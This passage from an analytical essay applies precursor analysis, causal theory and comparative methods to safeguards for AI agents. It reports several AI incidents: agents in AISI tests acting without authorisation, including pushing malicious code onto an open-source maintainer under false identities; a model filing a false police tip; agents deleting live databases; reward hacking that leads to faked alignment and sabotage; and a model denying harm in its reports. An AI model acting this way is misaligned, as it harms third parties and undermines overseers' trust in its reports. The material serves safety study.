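| The token allows it, an employee refuses | 0.2 × 0.9 | 18% |
| The token allows it, an employee approves, staff undo it | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.95 | 1.9% |
| All three barriers fail and the data are lost | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 | 0.1% |

Precursor analysis uses such a tree to measure how dangerous an actual near miss was. A precursor is an event that would have become an accident if further barriers had failed. The analyst works through four steps.

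1. Set the probability of the initiating event to 1, because it happened.
2. Set the failure probability of every barrier that failed to 1.
3. Leave every other barrier at its usual failure probability, including those that held.
4. Multiply the probabilities along each path to failure, and add up the paths.

If the token allowed the deletion and an employee refused it, the result is 1 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5%. If the employee approved it and staff had to undo it, the result is 5%, so the second near miss was ten times as dangerous as the first.

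The analyst takes the third step, even though the employee refused, to learn how dangerous the situation was. An employee who refused this time might approve on a busier day.

In the same tree, removing the confirmation step raises the risk of permanent loss from 0.5% to 5% for the near miss that the employee stopped. Even without the step, the data would have survived 95% of the time, because staff would have undone the deletion. But if any unwanted deletion counts as a failure, the employee's refusal was almost certainly necessary, because staff can only undo a deletion after it has happened.

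Each probability in the tree must also apply to cases where the earlier barriers have failed. Employees who are too busy to read a prompt may also be too busy to notice missing data. If they undo only half of the deletions they wrongly approve, the overall risk of loss is 1% rather than 0.1%.

### A storm at a nuclear plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) runs the Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which estimates how close events at American nuclear plants came to damaging a reactor core. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) dates the programme to the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island.

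The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains which events enter the programme. Plant operators must report certain events to the NRC, and a contractor screens the reports for possible precursors, such as a loss of outside power or of a safety system. This screening removes about 85% of the reports. Analysts study the rest with a computer model of the plant, built from event trees and diagrams of how each barrier can fail.

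An event can enter the programme even if there was no emergency. If a backup generator fails its monthly test, analysts may find that it could not have worked at any time since it passed the previous test, and calculate how much this raised the risk of core damage. They also take account of equipment that was out of service for planned maintenance. In general, an event counts as a precursor if the probability of core damage, or the increase in it, is at least one in a million. Some events that shut down a reactor must meet a higher threshold.

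On 10 August 2020, a windstorm damaged all six outside power sources at the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. The reactor shut down automatically, and two diesel generators powered its safety systems. Debris later clogged a strainer in the cooling-water supply to one generator, so operators bypassed the strainer. Both generators kept running until outside power returned, about 25 hours after the plant lost it, and the core was undamaged.

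The NRC's *Final ASP Analysis* (2021) set the probability of losing outside power to 1. It also treated the clogged strainer and a fire pump under maintenance as certain failures, but allowed for operators restoring the pump. It gave the generators their usual chance of failing, even though both had worked. The probabilities of the paths to core damage added up to 8 × 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 1,250, with an uncertainty range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500. In the most likely path, which contributed about 35% of the total, both generators fail, both systems that can pump water into the reactor at high pressure fail, and power does not return within 30 minutes.

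The analysts also tested the value of a safeguard called FLEX, which includes portable pumps and generators for emergencies. Without FLEX, the probability of core damage rose to 7.8 × 10⁻³, or about 1 in 130. Data on the reliability of the portable equipment were poor, so the analysts also tried more pessimistic assumptions. Assuming the portable equipment was ten times as likely to fail as permanent equipment raised the overall risk by 57%, and assuming human errors in using it were five times as likely raised the risk by 135%. Removing FLEX raised the risk by about 900%, so in the model FLEX still reduced the risk substantially under either assumption.

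However, the operators did not need FLEX that day, because the generators kept running. They discussed moving the equipment into position but decided against it. The storm would have ended the same way if the plant had owned no FLEX equipment. The tenfold difference is a prediction about similar storms, including some in which the generators would fail. By the NRC's figures, FLEX would prevent core damage in only about 7 of every 1,000 such storms. The analysis is therefore a good reason to keep FLEX, but it is not evidence that FLEX saved the plant.

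The generators did supply the power that day, so they are a better candidate for a safeguard that was necessary. But if both had failed, the plant would still have had several other ways to cool the core, including FLEX. Losing the generators would have made core damage more likely but not certain, so they only partly meet the first requirement.

### What a count of near misses leaves out

Organisations often just count their near misses, which treats them all as equally serious. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), American plants had 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024. Two of them, including the storm at Duane Arnold, accounted for about 65% of the total risk.

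The NRC found no statistically significant increase in precursors over the decade and concluded that its oversight and the plants' own risk management remain effective. That may well be true, but a flat trend can't show what would have happened under weaker oversight, and with 74 events in ten years, the analysis could easily miss a modest increase.

A perfect record of near misses can also be less reassuring than it looks. Suppose an agent has ordered 20 unwanted deletions, and only the last barrier stopped each one. By the calculation behind the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on that barrier's failure rate is still about 14% per challenge. At that rate, there would be a 95% chance of at least one failure in the next 20 challenges.

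The calculation also requires a record of every challenge. A failure may lead to an investigation, while a refused prompt may leave only an unread log entry. If each of the 12 companies with refusals had one, and the protected deployment that failed had one challenge, the step stopped 12 of 13 challenges. If employees had refused another 50 deletions without reporting them, it stopped 62 of 63. The number of reported near misses alone isn't enough to calculate either figure.

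A rising count of near misses is also hard to interpret. The Apolitical commentary notes that more reports may mean staff are noticing problems and speaking up. A falling count might mean that agents have become safer, that an earlier barrier now stops more of their mistakes, or that people have grown tired of filling in forms.

### Reassurance or warning

In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz considered how organisations can learn when important events rarely happen. They suggested studying each event in much more detail and from several points of view, and treating events that almost happened as additional experience. For example, an airline with no collisions can learn from near collisions. But March and his colleagues recognised that a near collision is ambiguous, because it is evidence both that the danger is real and that pilots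 can avoid it.

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, found that people tend to find near misses reassuring. They asked people, including NASA staff, to judge the manager of an imaginary spacecraft mission who had skipped some checks. The mission succeeded without a fault in one version, survived a fault by luck in another, and was ended by the fault in a third. People rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the success, and lower after the failure, although the manager's decisions were the same each time. Dillon and Tinsley also found that people who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who didn't. The near misses seemed to make the risk feel smaller, even when people had the same information about the odds.

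Those decisions were imaginary, so they can't show how large the effect is inside a real organisation. But the mistake is clear, because the manager's decisions were not what saved the mission.

Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that the effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. People who see a disaster that did not happen take it as a sign of resilience and become less careful, while those who see a disaster that almost happened take it as a sign of vulnerability and become more careful. The researchers found this pattern in scenarios about hurricanes, cruises and oil drilling. Readers may therefore be less careful after an incident report that includes only "no data were lost" than after one that adds "one barrier remained".

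Both interpretations can be partly right, because a near miss is evidence about two different rates. It suggests that challenges are more common than people thought and, if a safeguard stopped it, that the safeguard is more reliable. Suppose that a company expects one unwanted deletion order a year and thinks employees would approve 1 in 10. It holds these beliefs as strongly as if it had already seen one order in one year and one wrong approval in ten prompts. Over the next year, employees refuse four unwanted deletions. The company should now expect 2.5 orders a year and 1 wrong approval in 14. Its expected number of wrong approvals rises from 0.10 to 0.18 a year, so it has good reason to worry more, even though its safeguard worked every time.

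If employees had approved all four deletions and luck had saved the data, the company should expect 5 wrong approvals in 14, or about 0.9 a year. A report that records only "four near misses, no failures" would be the same in both situations.

Without near misses, people may infer too much from a single disaster. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, usefully separate the probability that a system malfunctions from the probability that the malfunction causes harm. Their example is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because of faulty software. They calculate a 98% chance of malfunction each time the firm deployed software by treating that loss as the average loss to expect, but an average can't be estimated from one loss. They also estimate that closer human oversight would have cut the loss by 83%,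 which assumes that only 15% of malfunctions would get past it. Records of malfunctions that staff at such firms caught in time would provide a better basis for the 15% figure.

### The AI Security Institute's runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a serious near miss in its July 2026 tests, when agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are safeguards against misuse. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code.

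Open-source projects use code review as a deliberate safeguard, but it was there for AISI only by chance, since AISI had not planned for a stranger to contain its experiment. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and rested on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

The maintainer's refusal was very probably necessary to keep malicious code out of the project, because the agent had already submitted the code and was pressing for approval. The evidence that the refusal was necessary to prevent harm to the project's users is weaker. Someone would still have had to run the code, and another developer might have spotted it first. AISI's security team also detected unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour, so it might have warned the project before anyone was harmed.

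It is also unclear how much the maintainer's own review contributed to the refusal. SC Media reports that an outsider, Sinan Can Demir, warned the maintainer that the submission contained malware, and that the agent then tried to discredit him. Without the warning, the maintainer might have refused the code anyway or might have accepted it. An investigator would need to know what the maintainer had noticed before Demir stepped in. Either way, one refusal is very weak evidence of how reliable such reviews are, because after a single success the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 95%.

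The runs provide even less evidence about the classifiers. AISI reported no runs with them switched on, so there is nothing to compare with the 10 in 122. The classifiers might have prevented the unauthorised actions in all 10 runs or in none. They might also have blocked the malicious code but allowed the messages to the maintainer.

Comparing the models doesn't show the effect of classifiers either, because both ran without them. Mythos 5 acted without authorisation in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. The difference may reflect how the models behave, how well they did on the task, or the fact that some later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Because of that reuse, the runs were also not fully independent.

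AISI identified several other conditions that may have contributed. Some instructions wrongly led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going beyond the intended limits. Nobody had told it to leave real organisations alone or not to deceive people, and the evaluation had no real-time monitoring. Faulty instructions can't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also went beyond the limits in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI is now adding real-time monitoring, tighter limits on internet access and checks that tasks are solvable. These are sensible precautions, but the 122 runs can't show which of them would have been enough to prevent the behaviour.

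AISI may be able to make a rough comparison from its own records. It says it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, and it is auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour. If the audit finds none, that would be some evidence for the controls, though differences in models and tasks might also explain the result.

AISI also doesn't know when the agent understood that its actions were affecting the real world. If the agent believed the maintainer was part of the exercise, the runs may be a poor guide to how such agents treat people outside tests. The maintainer's refusal would have mattered just as much whatever the agent believed.

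### Reporting near misses

The OECD's *Student Uncovers Rogue AI Attempting GitHub Supply-Chain Attack* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its public incident monitor, says that the system "caused harm" through this attempt to introduce malicious code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Anyone using such entries to compare near misses with failures would wrongly count this case as a failure.

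Aviation has a much older system for collecting near misses. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, describe the Aviation Safety Reporting System as the gold standard for voluntary reporting to a body that is not a regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines, has NASA run the system. NASA cannot punish anyone in the industry, and it can offer people who report anonymity and some protection from liability. Wei and Heim explain that reporting systems often need opposite designs for learning and for accountability, because people are less willing to report their mistakes to someone who may fine them.

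Neither voluntary reports nor incident databases can provide a failure rate, since nobody knows how many events went unreported. The NRC's programme is better placed to provide one because its reports are mandatory and the number of operating reactors is known. AI would probably benefit from both confidential reports, to reveal unfamiliar problems, and complete logs from a sample of deployments, to show how often each barrier holds.

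In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, National Security Agency, and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices for "control incidents". According to Eurasia Review, these are significant actions by highly capable AI agents that breach the limits on their task or on human oversight, without an operator or attacker directing them. The practices apply mainly to training and evaluation. The agencies recommend preserving evidence, telling the people affected, sharing suitable information, and checking that containment works before resuming.

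The Eurasia Review article calls for a common record of each event, covering the agent's assignment and tools, what it did, how people detected and contained it, and any effects on others. To support a claim about a safeguard, the record would also need to show which barrier stopped the event, which barriers had already failed, and which remained.

The definition also leaves out some of the most useful near misses. If an agent asks for permission to delete a database and accepts the employee's "no", it has stayed within the limits set by its task and by human oversight. The event is not a control incident, even though it could show whether the confirmation step was needed. Companies would have to record such refusals separately, with enough detail to show whether the deletion would otherwise have gone ahead and whether anyone could have undone it.

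## What if more than one safeguard could have stopped the failure?

Companies often have several safeguards against the same failure, which makes it harder to say whether any one of them was needed. Suppose a company's AI agent can't delete anything unless two employees, Ana and Ben, both approve. The agent asks to delete the live database, and both refuse at the same moment, without consulting each other.

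We can test whether Ana's review was necessary by asking whether the failure would have occurred without it, which lawyers call the but-for test. Her review fails the test because Ben would still have refused without it, and his fails because Ana would have. But with neither review, the agent would have deleted the database. If two managers each cut one of the reviews because the other was enough, both would have a sound argument, and the company would lose its data.

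The remaining claim is that the company needed at least one of the two reviews, so it could drop either one but not both. The general version, that every company needs at least one of them, is false if any company with neither review keeps its data after such a request. Companies that keep their data with only one review don't refute this claim, but they do refute the claim that the other review is necessary.

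After a failure, the same test gives the opposite result, making each safeguard look indispensable rather than superfluous. If the company had lost its database with neither review in place, either Ana's review or Ben's would have prevented the loss. If each of the four fixes in the legal commentary on PocketOS would have saved the data on its own, an investigator who adds up the losses each fix would have prevented will count that loss four times.

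### Three accounts of a cause

It seems odd to conclude that neither refusal helped save the database. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have proposed other ways to decide whether something caused an outcome.

In *Causes and Conditions* (1965), Mackie described a cause as an INUS condition: an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. Ana's refusal alone was insufficient to save the database, because the software also had to obey it and the agent had to have no other route to the data. Together, these facts were sufficient, and her refusal was a necessary part of them. But the combination was unnecessary, because Ben's refusal could have taken the place of hers. The same reasoning applies to Ben's refusal, so both are INUS conditions. However, for something to be the cause of a particular event, Mackie also required that no other sufficient combination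 be present. Each refusal was part of a different sufficient combination, so neither was the cause by itself under Mackie's test.

Courts face the same puzzle when two people light separate fires that merge and burn down a house. Under the but-for test, neither person caused the damage, because the other's fire would have burned the house down anyway. In *Causation in Tort Law* (1985), the legal scholar Richard Wright developed the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". It counts a condition as a cause if it was needed to complete some set of actual conditions that was enough for the outcome. Ana's refusal and the obedient software make up such a set, and without her refusal the set is no longer enough, so her refusal is a cause. Ben's refusal is a cause for the same reason, since the test allows more than one sufficient set.

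Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, both computer scientists, start by writing down how each variable depends on the others. Let A be 1 if Ana refuses and 0 if she approves, let B be the same for Ben, and let S be 1 if the database survives. Then

S = max(A, B).

Halpern and Pearl's earlier definitions allow the analyst, within limits, to give other variables values they did not actually have. If B is set to 0, changing A from 1 to 0 also changes S from 1 to 0, so Ana's refusal is a cause. Halpern's modified definition, published in 2015, allows the analyst to hold other variables only at their actual values. With B held at 1, changing A does not change S. Changing both A and B does, so the cause is the pair of refusals, and each refusal is only part of it.

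So people who agree on every fact of this case can still disagree about what caused the database to survive. Under Wright's account and the earlier Halpern–Pearl definitions, each refusal is a cause. Under Halpern's later definition, only the two refusals together are a cause, and under Mackie's account, neither refusal alone is a cause. A court has good reason to prefer Wright's answer, since otherwise each fire-setter could escape liability by pointing to the other's fire. Halpern's later definition is more useful to a company deciding which reviews to keep, because in this case it identifies the reviews that the company must not remove together.

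### The false tip in Philadelphia

In real cases, one safeguard often acts before the other can. On 18 July 2026, an Anthropic model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a website run by the Philadelphia Police Department, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The tip was filtered as spam and never reached the unit that vets tips. Human review would have been the next safeguard. Engadget's *An Anthropic model submitted a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* quotes a department statement that people must review and vet every tip before investigators follow it up.

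Suppose the failure is detectives following up a false tip, and the filter stopped a false tip that the reviewers would also have rejected. The filter was not necessary, because the reviewers would have stopped the tip without it. The reviewers were not necessary either, because the filter stopped the tip before they saw it. But it was necessary to have at least one of the two.

This time, all three accounts identify the filter as the cause. No reviewer actually rejected the tip, so there was no rival combination of conditions under Mackie's account and no rejection to include in a sufficient set under Wright's. In Halpern's later definition, the analyst holds fixed the fact that no reviewer rejected the tip, and removing the filter then lets the tip through. The filter can therefore be what stopped the tip even if the department would have been fine without it.

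Whether the department would have been fine depends on what the reviewers would have done, and there is little evidence about that. Fox 29's *Anthropic AI test generates fake homicide tip on Philly police website* reports that people review all tips, so an automated submission cannot bypass this safeguard. But a false tip might still convince the reviewers. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reprints the message, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 claimed to have seen someone matching the description near the street named on the page. A reviewer might have discarded something so vague, or passed it on as a weak lead.

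The filter is also hard to judge because officials did not explain why the tip went to spam. If the filter detected a sign of automated submission, it may catch similar tips in future. But it may instead have been triggered by an accidental feature of the message that the next false tip will lack.

If the failure is instead the submission of false information to the police, the filter and the reviewers came too late, and only Anthropic's own safeguards could have prevented it. The model was carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive. The Pulse of NH reports that the instructions did not prohibit submitting forms. A rule against submitting forms might have prevented the false tip, if the model had obeyed it. Anthropic has since added a validation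 step for future testing, according to Fox 29.

The case also shows that overlapping safeguards can delay the discovery of a failure. Because the filter dealt with the tip quietly, nobody at the department had a reason to complain to Anthropic. Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September, 72 days after it happened, and only then stopped the testing process. A complaint from a detective in July would probably have led Anthropic to stop it sooner.

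### Failures with more than one route

Hazards can also overlap, so removing just one may not prevent a failure. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues used the Halpern–Pearl framework to analyse crashes by simulated self-driving cars on tracks with obstacles in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026). In one crash, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 were enough to make the car hit obstacle 6, and so were obstacles 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 1 or only obstacle 3 did not prevent the crash, but removing both did.

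Yaacov and colleagues call obstacles 1 and 3 a "necessary explanation", meaning a minimal set whose removal prevents the failure. The name is a little misleading because there can be several such sets. Removing obstacle 6, which the car hit, would also have prevented that crash.

An AI agent can similarly have two routes to a failure. Suppose it can delete a database through either the hosting company's interface or a command line, and will use whichever is open. An investigator who considers blocking each route separately will find that neither block would have saved the data, and may reject both, although the company needed both. With Ana and Ben, either safeguard was sufficient, so neither was necessary. Here both are necessary, and testing them one at a time is again misleading.

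Yaacov and colleagues also measure an element's degree of responsibility, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal set that contains it. Obstacles 1 and 3 each get 1/2, while obstacle 6 gets 1. Ana's and Ben's refusals also get 1/2 each. If a third reviewer had also refused, each refusal would get 1/3. A low score is a useful sign that safeguards overlap, but it doesn't reflect how reliable they are. If Ben clicks "no" at random half the time, his refusal gets the same score as Ana's careful one.

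Even a correct finding of this kind may apply to only one form of failure. In the simulations, a crash counted as prevented if the car no longer failed in the same way, even if it hit a different obstacle instead. Similarly, an agent that can no longer delete a database might overwrite it.

### Comparing combinations of safeguards

Yaacov and colleagues could rerun each crash with any of the obstacles removed. Researchers who have only records must compare different cases instead. Qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), the Boolean method Hug tested for sensitivity to recording errors, is designed for such comparisons. The sociologist Charles Ragin introduced it in 1987 for sets of cases too small for ordinary regression.

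The analyst begins with a truth table, which lists every combination of conditions and the outcome that went with it. If two combinations have the same outcome and differ in only one condition, the analyst drops that condition because it made no difference there. Repeating this step reduces the table to the simplest combinations that fit the cases.

Suppose AI agents at six companies each try to delete live data, and the failure is permanent loss of that data. The companies differ in whether the agent's access token is limited, whether a person must confirm deletions, and whether staff can undo a deletion within 48 hours.

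| Incident | Limited token | Confirmation step | Undo window | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | Lost |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | Lost |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Saved |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes | Saved |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | No | Saved |
| 6 | Yes | No | Yes | Saved |

Incidents 1 and 2 differ only in the undo window, so the analyst drops it. Companies with neither a limited token nor a confirmation step lost their data. The shortest rule for the saved data is "a limited token or a confirmation step". Every company that kept its data had at least one of these safeguards, but neither was necessary by itself.

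Consistency and coverage measure how well such a rule fits. Consistency is the percentage of cases with the condition that also have the outcome. All three companies with a limited token kept their data, so the limited token has a consistency of 100%. Coverage is the percentage of cases with the outcome that also have the condition. Three of the four companies that kept their data had a limited token, so its coverage is 75%. The confirmation step has a consistency of 100% and a coverage of 50%. The two coverages add up to more than 100% because incident 5 had both safeguards.

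Real records often include cases with the same safeguards but different outcomes, so analysts may accept a rule if its consistency, the share of matching cases with the predicted outcome, reaches a threshold such as 80%. This works badly when failures are fairly rare. Among the 100 invented deployments, 39 of the 40 with a confirmation step did not fail (97.5%), and neither did 48 of the 60 without it (80%). The analyst would therefore accept both "no failure with the step" and "no failure without the step" as rules and drop the step as irrelevant, even though deployments without it failed eight times as often.

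### Empty rows

Three safeguards can be present or absent in eight combinations, and the six incidents cover only six of them. No company had all three safeguards, and none had a confirmation step alone. To reach the rule "a limited token or a confirmation step", the analyst must assume that the data would have survived in both of the missing combinations.

It seems safe to assume that the data would survive with all three safeguards, because companies with fewer safeguards kept theirs. The other assumption is more doubtful, because the only company that relied on a confirmation step without a limited token also had an undo window (incident 4). Perhaps an employee there approved the deletion by mistake and then undid it. If the analyst assumes only that extra safeguards never hurt, the records support a more cautious rule, that data survives with a limited token or with both a confirmation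 step and an undo window.

With four safeguards, there are 16 combinations. Six incidents leave at least 10 of them without a known outcome, and there are 2^10, or 1,024, ways to fill in 10 missing outcomes. Suppose the fourth safeguard is live monitoring, which the four companies that kept their data had and the other two lacked. The shortest rule is now "live monitoring". Both this rule and the old one fit all six incidents, but they give different answers for 8 of the 10 missing outcomes. Assuming that extra safeguards never hurt fills in only one missing outcome, and the two rules already agree on it. The analyst has no record of a company with monitoring but neither a limited token nor a confirmation step, so monitoring is chosen only because the analyst prefers shorter rules.

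Chris Krogslund, Donghyun Danny Choi and Mathias Poertner (2015) found in *Fuzzy Sets on Shaky Ground* that small changes in the analyst's settings can change results like these. Braumoeller (2015) showed in *Guarding Against False Positives in Qualitative Comparative Analysis* that even very convincing findings may be due to chance.

That can easily happen with the six incidents and the original three safeguards. If the two losses had fallen on companies at random, all 15 possible pairs of companies would have been equally likely. For 7 of those pairs (47%), the analyst could explain the losses perfectly with a single combination of one or two conditions, such as "no limited token and no confirmation step".

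Defenders of the method reply that analysts should reject rules that conflict with what they already know, rather than accept whichever rule is shortest, and then go back to the cases and trace how each outcome came about. In 5 of the 7 accidental rules, the presence of a safeguard leads to the loss, as in "companies lost their data when they had a confirmation step". Rejecting those 5 lowers the chance of an accidental fit from 47% to 13%. The reply is reasonable, but much of the conclusion then comes from the analyst's prior knowledge rather than from the six incidents.

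The table still helps identify combinations that nobody has observed. Where a good simulator exists, researchers can fill in some of the gaps without trying every combination. Yaacov and colleagues simulated a car on tracks with 19 obstacles. They always kept the obstacle that the car hit, which left 262,144 possible subsets of the other 18 to remove. When they checked the smallest subsets first, they needed 286 to 3,169 simulation runs, depending on the track, to find one whose removal prevented the crash. When they used estimated degrees of responsibility to guide the search, they needed 110 to 2,305.

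### Three remedies for one failure

Researchers can also train an AI model several times with different safeguards, as Anthropic did in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). Reward hacking means earning a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in the scoring rather than doing the task. For example, a coding model might make a program's tests pass without fixing the program.

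The researchers gave a pretrained model information about such tricks and then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, where the tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave more broadly, such as by pretending to share its developers' goals, cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage code. Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

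Three remedies were effective against the wider misbehaviour: stopping the model from cheating, making its safety training more varied, and telling it during training that cheating was acceptable. With the third, which the researchers call inoculation prompting, the model still learned to cheat, but cheating no longer led to the wider misbehaviour.

Inoculation prompting worked even though the model kept cheating, which suggests that developers don't have to prevent cheating to avoid the wider misbehaviour. If Anthropic had tested only the first remedy, people might have concluded otherwise. Neither inoculation prompting nor varied safety training seems necessary either, because other remedies worked without them. The misbehaviour appeared when none of the three was used, so the model needed some remedy, but one that nobody tested might also have worked.

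The remedies are interchangeable only for this failure. If the failure is cheating itself, as it would be for a customer who pays for working code, inoculation prompting is no substitute for preventing it. The remedies may also not be interchangeable for other models, or for forms of misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests did not cover.

### Safeguards that fail together

Two safeguards that each work well can provide little more protection together than one alone if they tend to miss the same cases. Suppose Ana and Ben each wrongly approve 10% of unwanted deletions. If their mistakes are independent, both will approve the same unwanted deletion 1% of the time. But if Ben always copies Ana's answer, this will happen 10% of the time, and his review adds nothing.

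Their mistakes can coincide even if they never communicate. Suppose that one unwanted deletion in ten is hard to recognise, perhaps because the agent has given the live database a harmless-sounding name. Each reviewer wrongly approves 55% of the hard requests and 5% of the easy ones, which is still 10% overall. The share that both approve is

0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² ≈ 3.3%.

That share is more than three times what it would be if the reviewers made mistakes independently, and 93% of it comes from hard requests. A third reviewer of the same kind would lower the share to about 1.7%, compared with only 0.1% for three independent reviewers.

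The paired reviewers of the ETS English test may be a real example. Both reviewers checked recordings the software had already flagged, so if each trusted the software, the second reviewer's opinion added little.

A spam filter and a human reviewer could also share a weakness, even though they seem less alike. Fluent prose and plausible local detail make a false tip less likely to look like spam and harder for a person to reject. Two AI monitors built on the same model would probably share more weaknesses, since a message that misled one could easily mislead the other.

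Investigators can't detect such a weakness from separate success rates. They need to know how both safeguards respond to the same cases, which is difficult when one acts first. The Philadelphia reviewers, for example, never saw the tip that the filter caught. The department could occasionally give the reviewers tips known to be false, including some that the filter had caught and some that it had missed. In the example with hard and easy requests, Ben wrongly approves 7.5% of the deletions that Ana refuses but 32.5% of those that she wrongly approves. If the Philadelphia reviewers showed a similar gap, the department would have much less protection than you would expect from the two separate success rates.

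## Can an experiment supply the missing comparison?

When a failure involves an AI agent, researchers can often produce the missing comparison. They can simulate the situation, run the agent in it, reset it, and run the agent again with one element changed. Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash had to imitate the pedestrian, driver and brakes, but a simulation of an agent incident can include the actual agent, because researchers can run the same version of a language model repeatedly.

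A single rerun is weak evidence because language models' actions are partly random. If an agent without a safeguard deletes data in half of its runs, a useless safeguard will appear to work half the time. Researchers therefore run the agent repeatedly with and without the safeguard and compare how often it fails. This can show how the safeguard changes the failure rate in situations like a particular company's incident, but not what would have happened in that incident.

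### The Replit deletion, rebuilt

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a database that belonged to Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, and held records of more than 1,200 executives. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, and he later recovered the data himself. SaaStr considered the biggest problem to be that the agent's development work used the same database as the live site, and wrote that separate databases would have prevented the deletion "entirely". Tom's Hardware reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had begun separating them "to prevent this categorically".

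Both are claims that separation is sufficient. Replit also improved its restore function and announced a mode in which the agent can only plan. If no similar deletion follows, outsiders won't know which of these changes was responsible. In an experiment, researchers can make one change at a time.

Wang and colleagues compared how often agents deleted live data when the tests shared a database with the live site and when they did not. In their replication, a user asks the agent to repair a broken search function in an application under a code freeze. A file in the project explains that testing and the live site share a database, and the test program recreates one of its tables each time it runs. An agent that runs the tests to check its repair therefore wipes 1,206 live records. In the matched control, the agent has the same task and the same reason to run the tests, but they use a temporary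 database, so running them does no harm.

Such a comparison is only as good as the match, so Wang and colleagues set five conditions for it.

| Condition | What it requires | In the Replit replication |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable hazard | Some way of acting causes the harm when the hazard is present | A deliberately reckless script wipes the live records |
| Harm needs the hazard | No way of acting causes the harm in the control | The same script leaves the live records intact |
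| Minimal difference | The two versions differ only in the hazard | Only the database that the tests use is different |
| Natural path | Ordinary work on the task leads to the hazard, with no more pressure than in the report | Programmers normally run tests after a repair |
| Fidelity | Every element comes from the report or a primary source, and neutral defaults fill the gaps | The code freeze and the shared database come from accounts of the incident |

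If the first three conditions hold, the difference between the two harm rates is a fair estimate of the hazard's effect in the replication. The other two conditions determine whether the hazard in the replication is the same as the one in the report.

After each session, a program inspects the files and the database to check whether harm occurred. It does not use the agent's own account, which can be unreliable. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash left out or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

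Agents wiped the live data in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. Because no failures occurred with separate databases, the probability of necessity is 100%, so separate databases would have prevented every deletion in this replication. But the second condition requires a control in which the agent cannot cause the harm. The zero therefore confirms that the experimenters built the control properly, but it can't show that Replit's own separation has no gaps. The PocketOS agent was working in a test environment when it found a token that let it delete live data, so a separate environment is not sufficient if the agent can find a way out of it.

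The models behind the 50% figure also differed widely. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna wiped nothing in 66 sessions with the shared database, so separating the databases would have made little or no difference for that model here. Lemkin may have been right about his own loss even if many people using other agents would be safe without his remedy.

### A hundred and eight replications

Wang and colleagues, who also rebuilt the first step of the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, started with 253 reported incidents. They corrected 76 records after checking more detailed sources. Another 2 conflicted with those sources. One was a report that an AI agent had deleted a season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. The researchers sorted the suitable incidents into 38 classes by setting and cause, prioritized the best documented in each class,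 and built 108 replications of 96 incidents.

This selection ensures variety, but because the situations were chosen for something having already gone wrong in them, the overall harm rates (18% to 33%, depending on the model) don't estimate how often agents cause harm at work. The harm rate in the controls was at most 1%, so the tasks alone caused hardly any of the harm.

For each replication, Wang and colleagues calculated how likely the difference in harm between incident and control sessions would be if the hazard had no effect, and corrected for running many tests. They classed 32 replications as supported, meaning that chance was a poor explanation for the difference. They called another 23 suggestive because harm occurred but the evidence fell short of that standard. In 51, no incident session caused harm, and the remaining 2 had no control. The suggestive results may often reflect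 only a shortage of sessions. With 15 sessions in each version and no harm in the control, 4 harmful incident sessions would barely reach the usual 5% significance level, even before the correction.

Of the 51 replications that at first showed no harm, 23 showed it when run with older or weaker models and no changes to the set-up. Another 16 showed it after changes consistent with the reports, such as giving the agent more turns or restoring a product feature that the report had left out. The controls received the same changes. These 39 replications brought the share with at least one harmful session to 89%.

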